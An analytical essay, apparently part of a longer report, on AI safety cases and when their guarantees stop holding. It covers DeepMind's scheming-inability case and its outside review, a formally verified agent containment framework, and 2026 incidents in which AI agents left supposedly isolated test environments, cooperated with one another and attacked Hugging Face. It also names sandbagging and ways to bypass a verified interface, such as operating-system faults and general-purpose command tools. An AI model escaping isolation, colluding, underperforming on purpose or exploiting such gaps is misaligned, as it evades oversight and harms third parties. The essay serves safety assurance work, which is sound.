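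The report's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. The same could happen to any of the records described above, because people who are already sure that a system is safe can list assumptions and dismiss defeaters without checking either.

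Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have been the best opportunity to prevent the accident. He suggested renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. In a lecture to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) argued that building a safety case can be tedious or rewarding, depending on people's attitude.

Bloomfield and Rushby want to replace paperwork with more rigour, by considering counterclaims at every step. They expect this to reduce confirmation bias without the long documents that result from adding unnecessary evidence "just in case". It would help a team that wants to find its mistakes, but a team that believes its aircraft is "safe anyway" can write superficial defeaters as easily as superficial claims. Outside reviewers are a better defence against that attitude, though Bloomfield and Rushby note that such reviewers usually arrive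 late in development. After the Nimrod report, the UK government agreed in principle to create a single regulator for military airworthiness, according to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*.

There is little evidence on whether structured arguments make systems safer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case for an advanced AI system, mentions interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Interviews can show what convinces experts, but experts can be wrongly convinced, as the people responsible for the Nimrod were. The paper also mentions largely negative findings by Graydon and Holloway on numerical measures of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby believe their own method avoids those problems, but they advise using its overall confidence figures only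 for comparisons. A direct test would compare the accident rates of similar systems with and without structured arguments, but it would take a long time because serious accidents are rare.

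## What safety cases for AI should record after implementation

AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the evidence in AI safety cases comes from tests. A test result, like a theorem, describes one version of a system, and developers change their systems constantly, so a safety case has to record which of its conclusions still hold after each change.

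### What developers publish

Many AI companies publish safety policies that set out how they will test their most advanced models for severe risks and protect against them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the independent AI evaluator METR, counts twelve such companies. A safety case is more specific, because it argues that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all moved towards using safety cases.

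In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Anthropic publishes risk reports. METR has reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report, one on models that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings and the other on the risks of automating AI research.

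OpenAI is still working out its approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, and requires a review before each move to the next stage.

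OpenAI also publishes a system card with each major model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists largely of test results, which cover attempts to get round the model's safeguards, its behaviour in realistic work and how well monitors can follow its reasoning. Two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, contributed evaluations.

Regulation now requires some of this reporting. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with the EU's AI Act and a California law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework follows the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI will review its reports on each model at least every six months, and revise them if the model's capabilities change or it is built into riskier products.

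*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute. The template is for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks, using tests of the model as evidence. Lee and colleagues list seven types of evidence that a safety case could use, one of which is formal methods.

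DeepMind's safety case, whose detailed argument is public, relies on test results, published expert opinion and DeepMind's own analysis of possible threats, rather than on formal methods. Its conclusion, like a theorem's, still follows only if certain assumptions are true.

### DeepMind's case under outside review

DeepMind's argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it.
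- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tasks that stand in for them.

Six reviewers examined this argument with Assurance 2.0, the method that records doubts as defeaters. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) praises DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument but finds neither premise well supported.

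DeepMind defends the first premise by comparing the model to an employee and arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm. Barrett and colleagues give two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after installing faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike example is enough to show that ordinary oversight can fail badly.

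For the second premise, the reviewers find moderate evidence that the model lacks these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks them when deployed. DeepMind tested the language model, which is one of eleven components in the reviewers' description of a deployed system. The others include memory, tools, access controls and human reviewers. A model that knows little about its situation in a short test could learn more from stored notes or web pages. The tests also assume that the model did not deliberately underperform, which DeepMind does not prove.

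The case also omits much of what a reader needs to tell when it no longer applies. It does not specify which tools the model can use, how many copies will run or what happens when DeepMind updates the model. DeepMind extends the conclusion to "immediate successors" within four months, without tying this to anything measurable. During those months its engineers will be trying to improve planning and reasoning, which could also make a model stealthier.

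Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state the model version, deployment type and capability level for which it holds, and the events that require a new assessment. They warn that without these, even a good safety case "degrades silently".

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want AI safety to rest on proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. Such a proof would cover situations that nobody thought to test, and it would not rely on the system behaving the same way in use as it does when it detects a test.

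Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. A proof about a real threat needs an accurate model of it, but for many of the worst threats, such as an engineered virus, the biology is too complicated to model and the starting conditions are too hard to measure.

The braking car example supports this objection. Its theorem covers only one car and one obstacle, yet the guarantee fails if the brakes are weaker than the engineers assumed. A world model that predicted how millions of people would respond to an AI system's advice would need far more assumptions, and hardly anyone could check them.

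Another obstacle has been the work of writing specifications and proofs by hand, which AI has helped reduce. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used language models to write both, and the proof checker Dafny then confirmed each part of the proof in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Making proofs easier to write does not answer Dickson's objection, because a proof checker cannot verify that a world model is accurate. Moon and Varshney avoid this problem by making a narrower claim that needs no model of the outside world.

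### A proof about the software around a model

A language model acts on the world through an agent framework, which is ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions such as reading a file. Moon and Varshney verified a small framework called PocketFlow and believe that nobody had verified an agent framework by proof before. Their policy has three rules:

- The agent may read files only in its own workspace.
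- It may use only tools on an approved list.
- It may take only a limited number of steps.

The proof makes no assumption about how the model chooses its actions and treats the model as a source of arbitrary requests.

1. Describe a simplified framework, and prove that each of its steps obeys the policy whatever requests arrive.
2. Prove that the detailed description of PocketFlow starts in a state that matches the simplified one.
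3. Prove that every step PocketFlow takes in response to a request matches a step that the simplified framework could take in response to the same request.
4. Prove that if the simplified step obeys the policy, the matching PocketFlow step does too.

By induction, every step of PocketFlow obeys the policy. The framework must refuse any request for a file outside the workspace. The guarantee covers every request the interface allows, including any that a scheming model might send. Developers can therefore retrain or quantize the model without voiding the guarantee, as long as its requests still go through the same interface. DeepMind's argument depends on what the model is unable to do, so the same changes could void it.

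For the guarantee to apply to a running system, every effect the agent can have on the outside world must go through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney identify three ways in which a deployed system could still fail:

- The proof that PocketFlow matches the simplified framework does not go through.
- An effect bypasses the interface, for example through a fault in the operating system.
- The policy omits something that its authors meant to forbid.

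Dafny detects only the first of these. Moon and Varshney also tested the compiled program with both permitted and forbidden requests, and it recorded only permitted events. But an effect that bypassed the interface would not appear in that record.

A policy failure occurred in their own experiments when they ran their method on a second agent, which looks up documents before answering, with a proof template designed for reading files. In one version, the language model that wrote the specification had access to the program's code. It detected that the template did not fit and left the relevant list of events empty. The rule that every event on the list must be permitted was then true because the list was empty. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three additional checks for meaningless specifications. The cruise control that always accelerates had the same fault, since its proof was correct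 but placed no limit on the controller.

Adding a tool could also void part of the guarantee. Suppose an engineer adds a general command line to the approved list instead of writing ten separate tools. The agent still follows the rule to use only approved tools, but it can now read any file by running a command. The framework records the command as a tool call and never checks it against the rule about files. Moon and Varshney warn that a general-purpose tool reduces the guarantee to whatever that tool allows.

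Moon and Varshney also argue that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable, because it depends only on ordinary software. This is true of the theorem but less convincing for the assumption that nothing bypasses the interface, since a more capable model is more likely to find a fault already in the operating system. They mention one such fault in Linux that went unnoticed for nearly a decade, and they recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage from a bypass.

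The guarantee covers only actions the framework can recognise, so it cannot establish that an agent is truthful or refrains from manipulating people. It also would not stop an approved action with harmful contents, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update, unless the policy checked those contents. Dickson's objection therefore still applies to many of the harms people worry about. For the rest, such as deleting files or sending data to an unapproved address, the proof is stronger evidence than any number of tests.

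### Isolation that failed in 2026

Two events in 2026 showed that developers can be wrong about whether an environment is isolated. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet and broken into companies' systems from environments that were supposed to be secure. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI named the Hugging Face attack as a reason for stronger safeguards. It tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

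About a month after that announcement, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI now trains these models without a live internet connection. It also has a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

These events voided no published theorem, but a theorem like Moon and Varshney's depends on assumptions like isolation. Like the braking car's cycle time, "the test environment has no internet access" is better stated as a claim supported by evidence, such as network logs. The September incident shows that developers have to keep this evidence up to date even after a repair. The emergency stop limits the harm if isolation fails, but an agent can still act in the seconds before the stop takes effect.

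### When to reopen a safety case

Participants in the workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested recording each assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence, so that the people who maintain the analysis can see which assumptions new information affects. A much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a new test result would prompt an update. Reviewing a safety case at fixed intervals, such as every six months, is simpler, but the paper warns that this is too slow when things change quickly and wastes effort when they do not.

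*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies this idea to certificates from outside auditors. Each certificate would list the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the model, and would specify which changes require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certificate would automatically be flagged or downgraded until somebody reviews it. Lee and colleagues describe dynamic safety cases, in which software connects claims to live measurements and keeps successive versions. They also note the practical difficulty that many companies build products on another company's model, which can change without notice.

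*Silent Updates* (2026) addresses this problem with three kinds of trigger:

- **Capability:** the model's scores or refusals change by more than a set amount, or it gains a dangerous ability. This requires a full re-evaluation.
- **Drift:** its answers to a large fixed set of prompts change measurably. This requires updated documents.
- **Components:** something other than the model's weights changes. The developer has to disclose this within a fixed period.

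The first two triggers would detect many of the effects of quantization, which can change how often a model refuses requests. But they depend on behaviour, so they would miss changes that void a guarantee while leaving behaviour almost the same. For example, a model trained on shuffled batches behaves much like one trained with Poisson sampling and may be equally accurate, and a verified network gives almost exactly the same answers after a change of chip.

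Formal guarantees therefore need to be rechecked whenever a change could break one of their assumptions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, lists what different changes can invalidate. For example, new sensors or software can invalidate timing limits, and a new model of how the system moves can invalidate its safety margins. A list like this would have connected the braking car's scheduler to its stopping distance.

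After a change, reviewing the claims it affects is usually enough. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends examining the likely effects of every change that matters for safety, including changes to tools, network services and the tasks users give the system. A small change may require repeating only a few tests, while a robot that gains new physical abilities may need a complete evaluation. An update should not go into use merely because it improves the average test score.

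### Three guarantees in one table

The table applies these practices to three guarantees that shortcuts voided. Claims, assumptions and evidence are standard parts of a safety case. The status works like certificate downgrading in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and the triggers follow Barrett and colleagues' recommendation. The privacy column describes one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with a noise multiplier of 0.5.

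| | SafeOpt with β = 2 | Shuffled DP-SGD | Verified network in single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | No trial on the machine is unsafe | Training satisfies ε = 1.96 at δ = 10⁻⁶ | No change smaller than the stated radius alters the label |
| Theorem | Every trial is safe with probability at least 1−δ | Privacy calculation for Poisson sampling | Certificate for exact arithmetic |
| Assumption | β is large enough for the whole run | Each record enters each batch independently | The network computes with real numbers |
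| Change made | β fixed at 2 | Records shuffled and cut into equal batches | The device rounds its results |
| Status | Void | Void at 1.96; a weaker guarantee of about 11.00 holds | Void; restored for inputs that pass a test with a rounding allowance |
| Evidence | No unsafe trials in 30 drone experiments; violations in 3.95% of simulated runs | Calculation showing that ε exceeds 10.99 in the worst case | No false certificates found at standard radii for ordinary networks |
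| Review trigger | New machine, kernel or noise level; any unsafe trial | New data loader, noise level, batch size or number of passes | New weights, precision, chip or mathematical library |

The status depends on whether the change contradicts the assumption, so good test results cannot improve it. The 30 drone experiments could support a claim about that drone's failure rate, and an engineer could put that claim in the safety case instead of the theorem.

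For private training, reporting the weaker guarantee takes a single edit. Its number looks much worse, which may be why people still report the old one.

The verified network's status varies by input, so the safety case should also state what share of inputs pass the stricter test. A reader who saw only the word "restored" would not expect that share to be as low as it was for colour photographs.

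The table is easier to complete now than when engineers made these changes. For shuffling, an accurate entry before 2024 would have been "void, size of the error unknown". Readers would still have learned from it that the published ε was not a guarantee.

### Cost and confidentiality

One round of a full review took Barrett and colleagues about four person-months of work, spread over three months. DeepMind's safety case was meant to last four months, so a similar review that began on the day of publication would have left one month to use the results. Developers who release new models every few weeks could not repeat such a review for each one.

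Even if reviewing everything after every change is impractical, the changes are still worth recording. Writing down which sampler or numerical precision a system uses takes minutes. Finding out what follows from a change can take years of research, as it did for shuffling, but a record lets readers see which questions are open. Machine-checked proofs are easier to keep current because a computer can recheck them after each edit. Rechecking PocketFlow's proofs takes seconds, although people still have to review the policy and the assumption that nothing bypasses the interface.

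Confidentiality is harder to resolve. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data on how much AI speeds up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

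Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that developers state that confidential evidence exists, explain which part of the argument depends on it, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company has begun to let four organisations work inside it, with rules for settling disputes and publishing results.

What reviewers can check depends on what they have access to. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the report. Reviewers who see only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the stated facts, but they need access to the code or its change history to discover that somebody changed the software without updating the report.

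Most entries in the table above, such as "shuffled" or "single precision", would reveal little of value to a competitor. But descriptions of gaps in a system's isolation could help an attacker, so it is reasonable to restrict them to reviewers.

### Precise entries for uncertain judgements

A table can make uncertain judgements look exact. All three guarantees above are void, but the evidence row shows that the consequences differ greatly. A reader who only counts void guarantees would treat them as equally serious.

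Adding numbers to a safety case does not necessarily help. Barrett and colleagues considered calculating how strongly each test supported DeepMind's claims, but decided to report only categories such as "weak" and "moderate" because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who did this work valued the thinking it required more than the result.

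Thresholds for review have the same weakness. *Silent Updates* describes its numbers as illustrative, and even a threshold that a company has adopted can be open to interpretation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

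Triggers for formal guarantees can be more objective than triggers for dangerous capabilities, which depend on judgement. For example, a program can detect a new version of the data loader, and an engineer can read the code to check whether it still performs Poisson sampling. It makes sense to use exact triggers for exact assumptions and to describe the other entries in words.

### Assumptions that nobody listed

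A record of assumptions can contain only those someone has thought of. Before 2017, such a record for Wi-Fi encryption could easily have listed the secrecy of the key but not how often a device installs it.

Outside reviewers can find some of the missing entries. Barrett and colleagues began by working out for themselves how an AI model inside Google could cause severe harm. They recommend that reviewers do this before reading the developer's analysis, so that it does not limit their ideas. They also wrote three arguments that the evidence does not justify deployment. One concerned human oversight, which the safety case relies on but does not describe in practical terms. AI systems can produce more work than people can check, and the people checking it stop paying attention when they receive too many alerts.

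Reviewers can also miss assumptions, so incidents remain an important source of new ones to list. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* includes incidents and newly discovered hazards among the changes that call for reviewing a safety case again. Incidents are most informative when every listed assumption held, because they show that the list is incomplete. Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and cooperating with one another before the attack on Hugging Face. A safety case that listed only "no internet access" would also have needed to list the assumption that the agents cannot communicate with each other.
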